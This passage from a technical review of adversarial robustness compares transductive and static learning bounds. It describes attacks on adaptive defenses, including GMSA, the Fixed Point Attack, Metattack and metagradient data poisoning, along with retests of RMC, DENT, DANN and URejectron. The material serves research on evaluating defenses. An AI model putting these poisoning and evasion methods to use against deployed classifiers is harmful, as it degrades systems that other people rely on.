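Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker send any input but allow the defender to abstain. Montasser and colleagues instead limit the attacker to a perturbation budget and require the defender to label every input. They prove that the defender makes few errors even if the attacker knows the adaptation rule, but only if the classes are far enough apart.

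### Transductive robust risk

The setting is the one-round game, with n labeled training examples and m test inputs. The attacker, who here also knows the source of the data, replaces each test input xᵢ with some zᵢ at a distance of at most γ. (Here γ is the perturbation budget, and ε is an error rate.) The transductive robust risk of a learner A is

E[ max over z₁, …, zₘ of (share of the zᵢ that A mislabels) ],

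where E is the average over random draws of the training and test sets.

The attacker picks one altered batch, and the defender's score is its error rate on that whole batch. The usual measure for a static learner finds the worst alteration of each input separately and averages the resulting errors. The two measures agree when the classifier is fixed, because altering one input cannot change the prediction for another. They can differ greatly when the defender learns from the batch.

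### A classifier that is stable around every received input

The learner of Montasser and colleagues uses as many test inputs as training examples, so m = n. From a class with VC dimension d, it picks any classifier h that meets two conditions:

1. Around each training example, h gives the correct label at every point within γ.
2. Around each received test input, h gives the same label at every point within γ.

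The defender can check the second condition without knowing any true labels, because it only keeps h's decision boundary away from the received inputs.

The attacker moved xᵢ by at most γ to produce zᵢ, and h is constant within γ of zᵢ. So h gives xᵢ and zᵢ the same label, although the defender never sees xᵢ. Every error on an attacked input is therefore also an error on the original.

Montasser and colleagues limit the number of originals that h mislabels with the same counting argument that limits Rejectron's abstentions. The class can label the 2n training and test inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways. If a labeling has s mistakes, the probability that they all fall in the test half is at most 2^(−s). With d = 10 and n = 10,000, there are at most about 2^143 labelings, so the probability that any of them has 150 or more mistakes, all in the test half, is below 1%.

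In general, with probability at least 1 − δ over the two draws, for every allowed attack and every h that meets the conditions,

error rate on the attacked batch ≤ ( d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ) ) / n.

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the first term is 1.4%, and allowing a 1% failure probability adds less than 0.1 percentage points. As with Rejectron, anticipating the defender's adaptation does not help the attacker, because a good draw protects the defender against every batch the attacker could send.

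The guarantee also holds if the attacker moves the training inputs by up to γ without changing their labels, because the first condition then makes h correct on the hidden originals. Montasser and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a version for neural networks that would use adversarial training to make the network's predictions robust on both the labeled examples and the received test inputs, and correct on the labeled examples.

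### Why the classes must be twice as far apart

Sometimes no classifier meets both conditions. The attacker can move an input by γ, and h must then be constant within γ of the new position. The defender can be sure of finding a suitable h only if some classifier in the class is correct everywhere within 2γ of the original inputs. The theorem assumes that such a classifier exists, which is more than the strong form of realizability requires.

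Threshold classifiers on a line show the difference. Suppose γ is 0.10 and, in both the training and test sets, all "no" inputs sit at one point and all "yes" inputs at another. The attacker moves every test input toward the middle.

| | Wide margin | Narrow margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original "no" and "yes" inputs | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| Distance from a cutoff at 0.50 | 0.25, more than 2γ | 0.15, between γ and 2γ |
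| Received test inputs | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Cutoffs that meet the first condition | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Cutoffs that violate the second condition | 0.25 to 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Cutoffs that meet both | 0.45 to 0.55 | None |

With the wide margin, the learner labels the whole batch correctly whichever cutoff it chooses. The theorem does not apply with the narrow margin, but a static learner that uses only the first condition would pick a cutoff between 0.45 and 0.55 and make no errors under any allowed attack.

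Montasser and colleagues have a second rule for when no classifier is perfect. For each classifier, the defender computes the share of training examples that violate the first condition and the share of test inputs that violate the second. It then picks the classifier for which the larger of these two shares is smallest. Let OPT(2γ) be the lowest robust error that any classifier in the class achieves when the attacker's budget is 2γ. The defender's error rate is then at most

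2 · OPT(2γ) + a term that shrinks like √(d/n).

The factor of 2 arises because h may mislabel a fraction OPT(2γ) of the originals and change its answer near another fraction OPT(2γ) of the received inputs.

This rule does badly with the narrow margin and equal numbers of "no" and "yes" inputs. A budget of 0.20 lets the two groups move past each other, so OPT(2γ) is 50% and the bound is 100%. A cutoff at 0.50 violates the second condition on every test input, so the rule rejects it in favor of a cutoff such as 0.30, which violates the first condition on half of the training examples and never violates the second. That cutoff labels everything "yes" and gets half of the batch wrong, and every other cutoff the rule might choose has the same error rate. The static learner makes no errors here, while adapting in this way is no better than random guessing. A weaker condition is enough for a defender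 that may abstain.

For images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the bound depends on the best robust error that any network in the class achieves at 16/255. The best static networks fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and they would fail on at least as many at 16/255. If no network in the class did better than these, the bound would be at least 50%, even with unlimited data.

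### How the static bounds caught up

In 2019, the same three researchers had proved that a static learner can robustly learn any class with a finite VC dimension. Their error bound was about d · d\*/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d\* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers: it is the largest number of classifiers for which some input produces each possible pattern of answers. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10. With that value, the bound falls to 1.4% at roughly 1.5 million examples, compared with 10,000 for the transductive bound. The transductive result therefore improved the error bound's dependence on d exponentially.

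This comparison favors transduction in two ways. The exponential gap is a worst case, since d\* equals d for many natural classes, such as halfspaces. The static bound also assumes less, because it needs a perfect classifier only within γ.

The exponential bound was still the best known for static learners when Montasser (2023) restated both results in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, relax the static problem by comparing a learner's robust error at radius γ with the best achievable at a somewhat larger radius. Doubling the radius gives the 2γ condition, and they point out that the transductive result fits this framework. Their static learner picks a classifier that is robust at the larger radius, then labels each input by a majority vote of that classifier's answers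 in a small region around it. The number of examples it needs grows only linearly with d, but it also grows with the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Two papers closed the gap in late summer 2026. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved that a static learner can achieve a robust error of order d/n at radius γ, without involving a larger radius. A single classifier that robustly fits all the training examples can still fail on new ones. Both papers therefore use bagging, which trains many such classifiers on random samples of the training data and takes a majority vote.

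Hanneke and Shaeiri train classifiers on random subsets that include each training example with probability 1/2, and their proof leaves out one example at a time. If the vote of the classifiers trained without example i is wrong at some attacked version zᵢ of that example, then at least half of those classifiers are wrong at zᵢ, while every classifier trained with example i is right there. A classifier's mistakes at these points therefore show which examples its training subset lacked.

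If there were many such examples, a substantial share of the subsets would produce classifiers that make many mistakes. But a class with a small VC dimension can produce relatively few patterns of mistakes, so many subsets would have to share one pattern and leave out all the same examples, which random subsets rarely do. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that the vote can fail on at most 60d of the left-out examples, however large the training set is.

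| Learner | Some classifier must be perfect within | Error bound | For d = 10 and n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, 2019 | γ | about d · d\*/n | Over 100% in the worst case |
| Transductive, Montasser and colleagues | 2γ | d · log₂(2n)/n | 1.4% |
| Static with a doubled radius, Ashtiani and colleagues | 2γ | about d · (input dimensions)/n | Over 100% for CIFAR-10 images |
| Static with bagging, Hanneke and Shaeiri | γ | about 60 · d/n on average | 6% |

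The transductive bound is still lower than the bagging bound for any realistic n, because log₂ 2n is far below 60. The difference is in constants, and the 60 comes from a short proof that was not designed to minimize it.

Montasser and colleagues left open whether a transductive learner could match the best robust error at γ rather than 2γ. Bagging also shows that it can, because a transductive defender can always use a static classifier. The improvement can be large when no classifier is perfect. Suppose the best classifier has a robust error of 3% at γ and 8% at 2γ. With unlimited data, the 2022 bound approaches 16%, while Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound approaches 3%.

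The older learner still has a clear advantage because it tolerates perturbed training inputs, while the 2026 results assume clean ones. It may also need less computation. Montasser considers static learners that can use the class only by requesting classifiers that robustly fit chosen data. In the worst case, such a learner needs at least d\* requests, or 2,047 for d = 10, no matter how many examples it has. With fewer requests, its robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3.

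The transductive learner needs only one classifier, but finding it may be harder because it involves fitting inputs whose labels are unknown. The hard cases in Montasser's proof also do not satisfy the equivalent of the 2γ condition. Nobody has yet shown that transduction requires less computation on the same problem.

### Converting a transductive learner into a static one

In ordinary learning, transductive and static learners are about equally powerful. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) sketches conversions in both directions that change the error and the number of examples only by low-order factors. In the conversion that Montasser and colleagues examine, the static learner fills up the test batch with half of its own training examples, which gives

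static error with n examples = transductive error with n/2 training examples and n/2 test inputs.

Under attack, the equation no longer holds, because these stand-ins are unaltered and the attacker knows which input counts.

An artificial example shows how much this can matter. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to a million, γ is 0.1, and the true label is always "no". Each classifier outputs "yes" near at most one whole number and "no" everywhere else, so the VC dimension is 1. Montasser and colleagues' learner may pick any classifier that meets its two conditions. Suppose it searches for an altered input and picks the classifier that outputs "yes" there, if the training data allow it.

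In a batch of 10,000 inputs, hardly any share the same number, so the attacker can cause only a few errors. In the static version, the attacker alters only the scored input. The learner answers "yes" on it almost every time, and the error rate rises from below 0.1% to nearly 100%.

The conversion can also understate a learner's error. For example, a learner might label everything correctly unless it finds two or more altered inputs, in which case it mislabels them all. Its transductive robust risk is 100%, but its static version never makes an error. The static error is therefore not always an upper bound on the transductive one, although Montasser and colleagues describe it as a loose upper bound.

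The failed conversion rules out only one way of building a static learner, so it does not prove that transduction is easier. Other ways may work. In the whole-number example, a static learner that always answers "no" is perfect. Montasser and colleagues claimed only that transductive robust learning might be inherently easier.

The 2026 results show that, in the worst case over all classes of VC dimension d, a static learner's error under attack is of order d/n, which is the best possible rate even without an attacker. Unlabeled test inputs do not improve that worst-case rate in ordinary learning, so transduction can reduce the error by little more than a constant factor.

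The gain can still be large on particular problems, such as the ones Chen and colleagues constructed. The new bounds imply that the training sets in those problems are small relative to the VC dimension of any class that contains a robust classifier. Unlabeled inputs can then make up for scarce labels. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (2022) proves that a robust learner with unlabeled examples may need arbitrarily fewer labels than one without, using no more data in total, and that ordinary learning has no such gap. However, those unlabeled examples are clean, while a transductive defender has to learn from inputs the attacker has already altered.

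## How an attacker anticipates retraining

The guarantees in the last two sections give no useful numbers for neural networks, so evidence about their robustness has to come from attacks that account for the retraining. Chen and colleagues proposed that the attacker simulate the retraining several times and look for inputs that fool all the resulting models.

### One optimization problem inside another

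The attacker's problem in the one-round game is bilevel, because the defender's model comes out of its own training. Chen and colleagues write it as

maximize L_a(F\*, U′) over the allowed U′, where F\* minimizes L_d(F, D, U′) over all models F.

Here L_a is the attacker's loss, computed with the true labels, and L_d is the loss the defender minimizes when training on the labeled data D and the unlabeled inputs U′.

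A small change to U′ affects the attacker's loss in two ways, and the full gradient is their sum:

(effect of U′ on the loss with the model held fixed) + (effect of the model on the loss) × (effect of U′ on the model).

PGD on a fixed model computes only the first term. Suppose the defender sets a cutoff at the mean of the four points it receives and labels points above it "yes". The original points are 0.30 and 0.40, which are "no", and 0.60 and 0.90, which are "yes", so the cutoff would be 0.55. The attacker may move each point by up to 0.04. PGD against a fixed cutoff moves every point toward it, to 0.34, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.86. The mean is still 0.55, and the defender labels all four correctly. An attacker who includes the second term moves the last point away from the cutoff instead, to 0.94, because this raises the mean. The cutoff is then 0.57, and the defender wrongly labels 0.56 "no".

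The second term is easy to compute in this example because moving a point shifts the mean by a quarter as much. Chen and colleagues give three reasons why the problem is much harder with neural networks.

- **Retraining is not differentiable in practice.** They considered replacing Γ with a smooth approximation from the theory of neural tangent kernels, which describes how very wide networks train, but found no version of the theory that covers learning from unlabeled inputs.
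- **The attack set changes the model it has to fool.** It is easy to fool the model that came out of an earlier draft. But the revised draft produces a different model, and success against the old one may say nothing about the new one.
- **The outcome can be random.** If the defender uses private randomness, fooling the one model that a rehearsal happened to produce is not enough.

### From transfer attacks to GMSA

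Chen and colleagues never compute the second term in their attacks. They hold the models fixed while running PGD and account for retraining only by choosing which models to attack.

A transfer attack on the starting model has no foresight at all. The Greedy Model Space Attack, or GMSA, adds rehearsals:

1. Start a list that contains only the starting model.
2. Use PGD to find a draft that does as much damage as possible to all the models on the list together.
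3. Run Γ on that draft and record the loss of the resulting model on the same draft.
4. Add this model to the list and go back to step 2, until the planned number of rounds is complete.
5. Submit the draft with the highest recorded loss.

The Fixed Point Attack is the same procedure except that step 2 attacks only the newest model. Chen and colleagues adapted it from a 2018 method by Jonathan Lorraine and David Duvenaud for tuning the settings of a training run. It is named for the hope that the drafts will settle on a fixed point, a U′ that fools the model trained on it. With a single round, both procedures reduce to the transfer attack.

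There are two versions of GMSA, which combine the losses on the listed models F₀, …, Fᵢ differently:

- GMSA-AVG maximizes the average of L(F₀, U′), …, L(Fᵢ, U′).
- GMSA-MIN maximizes the smallest of them, so it concentrates on whichever model the draft currently fools least.

Chen and colleagues ran ten rounds in most of their experiments, so the attacker retrained ten times and the defender only once. They ran only three rounds against DENT. RMC adapts to each input separately, so ten rounds on 1,000 test images take 10,000 adaptations.

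The PGD steps also take more computation as the list of models grows. With 100 steps per round, ten rounds of the Fixed Point Attack require 1,000 gradient computations per image, while GMSA-AVG requires 5,500. Chen and colleagues found GMSA-MIN harder to optimize and multiplied its number of steps by the length of the list. If every step evaluates every listed model, the total is 38,500 evaluations per image. These amounts of computation are feasible for small networks, and a defense offers little protection if it relies on attackers being unable to train a model ten times.

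### Two models and three attacks

A toy example shows why attacking the whole list can work when attacking the newest model does not. Suppose Γ can produce only two models, A and B, and the attacker can choose among three attacked batches. For each batch, the table gives both models' error rates and the model that Γ produces from that batch.

| Attacked batch | Errors of model A | Errors of model B | Retraining produces |
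|---|---|---|---|
| **u1** | 90% | 10% | B |
| **u2** | 10% | 90% | A |
| **u3** | 70% | 70% | A |

The Fixed Point Attack starts with model A. The attacker picks u1, which does the most damage to A. Retraining on u1 produces model B, which has an error rate of only 10% on u1. The attacker then picks u2 to fool B, but retraining on u2 produces A again, which has an error rate of only 10% on u2. The attacker alternates between u1 and u2 forever and never tries u3, because it is never the best attack on the newest model.

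GMSA also begins with u1, but its list then contains both models, A and B. The average error rate across the two models is 50% for u1 and u2, and 70% for u3. The lower of the two error rates is 10% for u1 and u2, and 70% for u3. The average and minimum versions of GMSA therefore both choose u3 in the second round, and the defender's error rate is 70%.

The two versions can make different choices. If u3 caused only 40% errors on each model, GMSA-AVG would choose u1 or u2 in every round, however many copies of A and B the list contained, and would end up causing 10% errors. GMSA-MIN would still choose u3 and cause 40%. But GMSA-MIN can needlessly optimize against an early model that is unlike anything the final draft will produce. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, neither version was always stronger.

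Without u3, the example works like the earlier one with attacks a and b. Even an attacker who predicts the defender's model perfectly can't cause an error rate above 10%. GMSA fails here because no stronger attack exists, and the defender gains real robustness by moving last.

But GMSA can also fail when a good attack exists. Suppose a fourth batch, u4, causes 60% errors on A and 5% on B, and retraining on it produces A. Submitting u4 would then cause 60% errors. However, u1 causes more errors than u4 on A, on average across A and B, and on whichever of the two makes fewer errors, so an attacker using the Fixed Point Attack or GMSA never tries u4. With only four batches, the attacker could retrain on each one, but images can be altered in far too many ways for that.

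### The bet on transferability

Chen and colleagues call u4's kind of attack "brittle", because it works only against the particular model it produces. They propose that attackers give up on brittle attacks and look for sturdier ones, by solving

maximize over U′ the minimum, over all Ū near U′, of L(Γ(Ū), U′).

The models Γ(Ū) for all these neighboring batches make up the model space. U′ is one of its own neighbors, so the minimum is at most L(Γ(U′), U′). If Γ is deterministic, a batch therefore does at least as well against the real defender as it does on this objective. GMSA approximates the objective, using the models from earlier drafts as a sample of the model space. This sample may not include the model that the final draft produces, so the attacker has to check each draft in step 3.

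The approach depends on adversarial examples transferring from one model to another. A 2017 conjecture by Tramèr and colleagues, which Głuch and colleagues discuss, was that if two models are accurate on a task but not robust, attacks on one also fool the other. The conjecture is false in general, but it is better supported when the models belong to the same class. An adaptation rule usually produces models with the same architecture from the same labeled training data, which favors the attacker. A defender would want a rule whose models fail on different inputs.

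In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, the revised paper described earlier, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) ask the general form of the same question: if every model has some attack that fools it, is there one attack that fools them all? They point out that if there isn't, each attack fails against some model, but possibly a different one each time, so it doesn't follow that any single model is safe. The toy example without u3 is one such case.

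Their theorem doesn't determine which classification tasks have a transferable attack and which have a defense. Its guarantees are also modest. With one choice of constants, the attack causes at least 10% errors while changing the rate of flagged inputs by at most one percentage point. The alternative is a defense that keeps errors to 25% or flags attacked inputs at a rate that differs from the normal one by as little as 0.005 percentage points. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether something like u3 exists for a particular defense.

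### Metattack: differentiating through training

If the model is small enough, the attacker can compute the missing second term. Zügner and Günnemann did this for graph networks in 2019, with an attack now known as Metattack. They treat the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, and calculate how changing the graph would affect the trained network's loss.

Training by gradient descent is a sequence of steps. If θ_t stands for the network's weights after t steps, G for the graph and α for the step size, then

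θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α · (gradient of the training loss at θ_t and G).

Differentiating both sides with respect to G shows how the graph's influence on θ_{t+1} follows from its influence on θ_t. This influence is zero at first because the starting weights don't depend on the graph, and the attacker can track it through all 100 training steps. Combining the graph's influence on the final weights with their effect on the loss gives the second term. The gradient with both terms is the metagradient.

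An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker can't change it slightly, as it could a pixel. Instead, it uses the metagradient to score every possible edge flip, flips the edge with the highest score, retrains from new random weights and repeats. Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, has about 3.9 million pairs of papers, and a single metagradient scores them all. With a budget of 5% of the edges, the attacker does this 399 times. That is far more retraining than GMSA requires, but the substitute model that Zügner and Günnemann's attacker retrains is a simplified two-layer network that trains quickly.

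They compared the metagradient with attacks that account for less of the retraining. The table gives the error rate of a standard graph network after training on the attacked version of Cora-ML.

| How the attacker chooses edges | 5% of edges changed | 10% of edges changed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Gradient on the newest trained model, with its weights held fixed | 17.2% | 17.6% |
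| Random changes guided by the true labels | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Sum of gradients on the models along one training run, each held fixed | 21.8% | 28.1% |
| Metagradient | 22.0% | 37.3% |

The attacker in the second row retrains after every flip but attacks only the newest model, much as in the Fixed Point Attack. This had almost no effect and did worse than random changes made by someone who knew the labels. Summing gradients over many fixed models is more like GMSA-AVG, although the models come from successive steps of one training run rather than from separate runs. At 5%, it was nearly as effective as the full metagradient, and it requires much less memory because the attacker does not need to store the weights from every step. At 10%, the metagradient was clearly better.

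Zügner and Günnemann also tested whether the damage came through training. After an attack on 25% of the edges, a network with weights trained on the clean graph was 83% accurate on the attacked graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. The attack would therefore have looked nearly harmless in a test against a fixed model. With weights trained on the attacked graph, accuracy was 40% on the attacked graph and 52% on the clean one.

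An attacker's simulation of retraining doesn't have to be accurate. In a version of Metattack that uses predicted labels for the test nodes, cutting the simulation from 100 training steps to 10 raised the error rate on Cora-ML from 24.5% to 29.7%, with 5% of the edges changed. But on a network of political blogs, the same cut lowered the error rate from 22.5% to 17.4%.

Researchers still use Metattack to test defenses. *RGDM* (2026), which adds synthetic structure to a graph before training, includes a test in which the attacker knows about the defense and alters the final, augmented graph. Even exact gradients can mislead an attacker on graphs, because they estimate the effect of each edge flip separately. *EvA* shows cases where flipping several edges together has a different effect than those separate estimates suggest, and it uses an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. Such a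 search could in principle handle any adaptation rule, differentiable or not, but the attacker would have to retrain for every candidate.

### Gradients through larger training runs

Memory used to be the main obstacle to using Metattack's method on larger networks. Automatic differentiation stores the intermediate results of every operation, which takes terabytes even for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues largely removed this obstacle in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few checkpoints and reruns parts of the training to recover the states in between. For a run of 10,000 steps, it can work with about 40 stored states and the computation of five training runs, plus the computation for the differentiation itself. The researchers computed exact metagradients for models with up to two billion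 parameters.

For standard training procedures, exact gradients were often infinite or useless, because tiny changes to the data had erratic effects on the trained model. Engstrom and colleagues therefore modified the training to make it smoother, for example by using wider networks and scaling down the final layer's output.

An attacker can't modify the defender's training, but may be able to plan the attack using a smoother substitute training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with a poisoning attack that replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They retrained from new random weights and reshuffled the data at every step of the attack, so the poisoned images had to work across many initializations and data orders. The attack reduced the smooth procedure's test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same images reduced a standard procedure's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, while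 the best earlier attack under the same restrictions had reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

This considerably weakens the first of the three difficulties. Training is a long chain of differentiable operations, and the practical problems are smoothness and the amount of computation required. It is still uncertain whether the method would defeat a transductive image defense, because the attacker in this experiment could choose any valid pixel values and the defender trained on the poisoned images with labels. Neither is true in the one-round game, although the attacker there can alter every test input.

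No published attack from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply metagradients to such defenses or otherwise improve directly on GMSA. Recent attacks on test-time adaptation mostly have other goals. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, for example, presents an attack meant to cause misclassification only of inputs that carry a trigger. Some attacks also account for less of the adaptation than GMSA does. The Distribution Invading Attack, for instance, starts from a bilevel objective, but *FedPoisonTTP* describes a common shortcut that replaces the adapted model with the current one.

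### When GMSA fails

If GMSA succeeds, the result is conclusive because the referee has counted errors by the defender's actual model. A failure is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the defense is robust, that only brittle attacks work, that PGD was too weak, or that ten rehearsals were too few to represent the models the defender might produce.

The attacker can narrow this down using the losses computed during the attack. If a draft fools every model on the list but not the newly retrained one, the list is a poor sample of the model space, and the attacker should add more models, including several trained on the same draft with different random choices. If PGD can't find a draft that fools all the listed models at once, either the models have no common weakness or PGD needs more steps and restarts. A defense looks considerably better if its robust accuracy stays level as the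 attacker increases both.

Even then, the measured accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as it is for static models, but it has been tested less thoroughly than theirs. Chen and colleagues describe GMSA as the simplest possible use of their principle and propose it as a baseline. Resisting a transfer attack or the Fixed Point Attack is even weaker evidence of robustness, since they found a defense that resisted both but collapsed under GMSA.

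## What anticipating attacks did to published defenses

Chen and colleagues used GMSA to retest two published defenses, RMC and DENT, and a third defense, DANN, which they built from an existing training method. Under AutoAttack, all three had looked much more robust than the static models they started from. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the PGD column, the attacker targets a static model and ignores the adaptation, while the Fixed Point Attack and GMSA anticipate it.

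| Defense and starting model | Starting model alone, AutoAttack | Defense, AutoAttack | Defense, PGD | Defense, Fixed Point Attack | Defense, stronger version of GMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary training | 0.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarial training | 44.3% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| DENT, most robust of seven starting models | 58.0% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
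| DANN, ordinary training | 0.0% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% |

The RMC and DENT results come from 1,000 randomly chosen test images, so sampling error can shift each percentage by up to about three points. Several settings favored the defender. The defender's random choices always differed from the attacker's, the attacker never saw RMC's internal state, and the inputs arrived in their natural order.

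### RMC and the outdated model

RMC fine-tunes the network on training images similar to the one it has to classify. However, an attacked picture of a car may look like a truck to the network. The picture's nearest neighbors among ordinary photographs would then mostly be trucks, and fine-tuning on them would reinforce the mistake. RMC therefore also searches a store of attacked training images with known labels. Attacked images that look like trucks to the network come from many classes, so the neighbors have mixed labels. *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing* argues that training on these neighbors makes the network unlearn the patterns that attackers exploit. After each answer, the network also trains briefly on ordinary examples.

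The original paper reported that RMC raised accuracy under PGD from 6.7% to 87.5% for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and from 44.3% to 80.7% for an adversarially trained one. In these tests, the attacker knew the trained network but targeted it as it was before adaptation.

In the retest by Chen and colleagues, RMC with an adversarially trained network scored 77.9% under AutoAttack but only 39.6% under GMSA. The same network without RMC scored 44.3%. Five repetitions with different random seeds averaged 38.5% with RMC and 43.6% without it, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison somewhat favored RMC, because the static network faced AutoAttack, while GMSA used 40-step PGD without restarts. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, RMC reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.7% to 58.8%. RMC improved accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10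 images from 83.2% to 90.9%, so the fine-tuning seems to trade some robustness for ordinary accuracy.

RMC's developers had already found much of this weakness. PGD-Skip, their attack on the model left by the previous round, reduced RMC's accuracy on the ordinarily trained network to 14.9%. The Fixed Point Attack, which also simulates the upcoming update, reduced it to 8.5% in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments differ in other details, but attacking the latest model clearly caused most of the drop in accuracy, and predicting its next update added little.

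The developers also measured how much the network learned from earlier inputs by switching off the final update, so that the attacker faced the same network that would make the prediction. Robust accuracy rose from 6.7% at the start to 26.2% after 5,000 inputs. RMC had therefore gained some robustness from the test inputs, but less than adversarial training provides.

RMC's developers argue that real attackers could rarely carry out PGD-Skip, because they would have to see every input that other users send and then submit their own image before anyone else's arrived. The developers tested weaker attackers against RMC+, a version that also keeps refreshing its stored attacked images. Its accuracy was between 41% and 52% when 50 other inputs arrived before the attack, and between 43% and 69% when the attacker knew 70% of the earlier inputs but not their order. These attackers still ignored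 the upcoming update, so a better attack might reduce the figures. Chen and colleagues' attacker, however, supplied the entire sequence of inputs, so their results don't establish how well RMC would work when other users are also sending inputs.

Even without secrecy, RMC has the practical advantage that the operator can add examples of a newly discovered attack to the store without retraining the network. But RMC adds a delay of about one second per image on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 40 seconds on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

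### DENT and high-confidence mistakes

DENT makes predictions more confident by adjusting the settings of only a small part of the network, the batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. The version that Chen and colleagues tested adjusts these settings separately for each image, in six steps.

Wang and colleagues reported that this version raised one adversarially trained network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 82.3%. In their test with DENT's updates switched off during the attack, an adversarially trained network scored 42.0% alone and 50.0% with DENT. They took this as support for the idea that the defender gains an advantage by moving last.

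AutoAttack is poorly suited to this second test. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that it returns the original image when it fails, and that it isn't designed to make the model more confident in a mistake once the label has changed. Many of the images DENT received were therefore unaltered or only just misclassified, and a small update can correct an image that lies barely across the decision boundary.

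Chen and colleagues instead looked for images that the static model misclassifies with high confidence. For each image, they ran PGD 14 times, for 100 steps each. In five runs they accepted any wrong class, and in each of the other nine they targeted a different one. They kept the result for which the model gave a wrong class the highest probability. Making predictions more confident does not help on such images because it tends to reinforce the wrong answer.

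The new PGD attack removed nearly all of DENT's advantage. On the most robust starting model, DENT scored 59.5% under this attack, compared with 58.0% for the static model under AutoAttack. Rehearsing DENT's updates made almost no further difference. DENT's lowest score on each of the seven starting models ranged from 0.6 points below the static model's score to 2.4 points above it. DENT scored higher on six of the seven, so there may be a small real gain, but AutoAttack is also a stronger test of the static models than PGD is of DENT.

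The attacker used some knowledge of DENT, since a high-confidence mistake is a natural goal against a defense that increases confidence. But it never had to run DENT or predict the model DENT would produce.

Sorting the images by label did more damage, reducing DENT's robust accuracy on the most robust starting model to 50.3% and leaving all seven defended models between 2.5 and 7.7 points below their static versions. Against AutoAttack examples transferred from the static model, sorting reduced DENT's score from 64.4% to 58.0%, the same as the static model's. DENT's gain against that attack therefore depended on batches with a natural mix of classes.

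Wang and colleagues also argued that DENT works with existing networks without retraining them, and that it still helped when only one image in a batch of 16 was adversarial. They added that a defender can answer a stronger attack with more computation. With the simpler version of DENT, which uses the same settings for a whole batch, robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.3% after 20 steps and 76.1% after 40. Ten steps take about 26 times as many operations as the static model, but Wang and colleagues suggest that some users may prefer "slow and strong to fast and wrong". They also suggested a new benchmark with rules for how both attacker and defender may adapt, which still makes sense. The reported gains from extra steps are less convincing because they were measured against AutoAttack.

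### DANN and the need for rehearsal

Other researchers developed the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) to help a classifier work on a new kind of input, such as drawings instead of photographs. An encoder turns each image into a set of features. One part of the network predicts the label from those features, and another, the discriminator, predicts whether the image came from the training set or the test set. Training adjusts the encoder so that its features are useful for predicting labels but not for telling the two sets apart.

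Nobody had published DANN as a defense against adversarial examples, so there was no earlier claim to overturn. Chen and colleagues used it to see whether making attacked test images resemble training images would make them easier to classify. They trained a new network from scratch for each attacked test set, using the set's images but not their labels.

DANN did well on the easier tests. Without adversarial training, it scored 66.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 39.5% for a static adversarially trained network. It scored 54.0% under the Fixed Point Attack, but only 5.5% under GMSA-AVG and 8.6% under GMSA-MIN.

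The gap between 54.0% and 5.5% suggests that DANN's successive models failed on different images when the attacker targeted only the latest one, but shared weaknesses that an attack on all of them could find. The attacker had to keep the models from earlier rehearsals. Knowing the adaptation rule was not enough, because the Fixed Point Attack uses it too.

On MNIST, the choice between the two versions of GMSA also mattered. DANN scored 96.8% under the Fixed Point Attack, 79.4% under GMSA-AVG and 6.2% under GMSA-MIN. Testing with GMSA-AVG alone would have made DANN look fairly robust.

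Croce and colleagues retested nine other test-time defenses, most of which clean up individual inputs, and found that none was significantly more robust than static defenses. The best result in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from a defense that repeats adversarial training after the attack.

### URejectron on traffic signs

URejectron can abstain, so it can fail by accepting misclassified images or by rejecting images the classifier would have labeled correctly. Chen and colleagues found both problems when they applied it to photographs of German traffic signs. They used Goldwasser and colleagues' implementation of the one-round version from the handwriting experiment.

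A classifier trained on 63,000 images of ten kinds of signs was 99.6% accurate on held-out images. Each test batch contained equal numbers of normal and adversarial images. The attacker targeted only the classifier and did not try to anticipate where URejectron would abstain.

PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images to 3.7%, but URejectron recognized and rejected these images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small total change instead of limiting the change to each pixel, reduced accuracy to 0%. URejectron accepted many of these images because they were so similar to ordinary ones, and the error rate was high.

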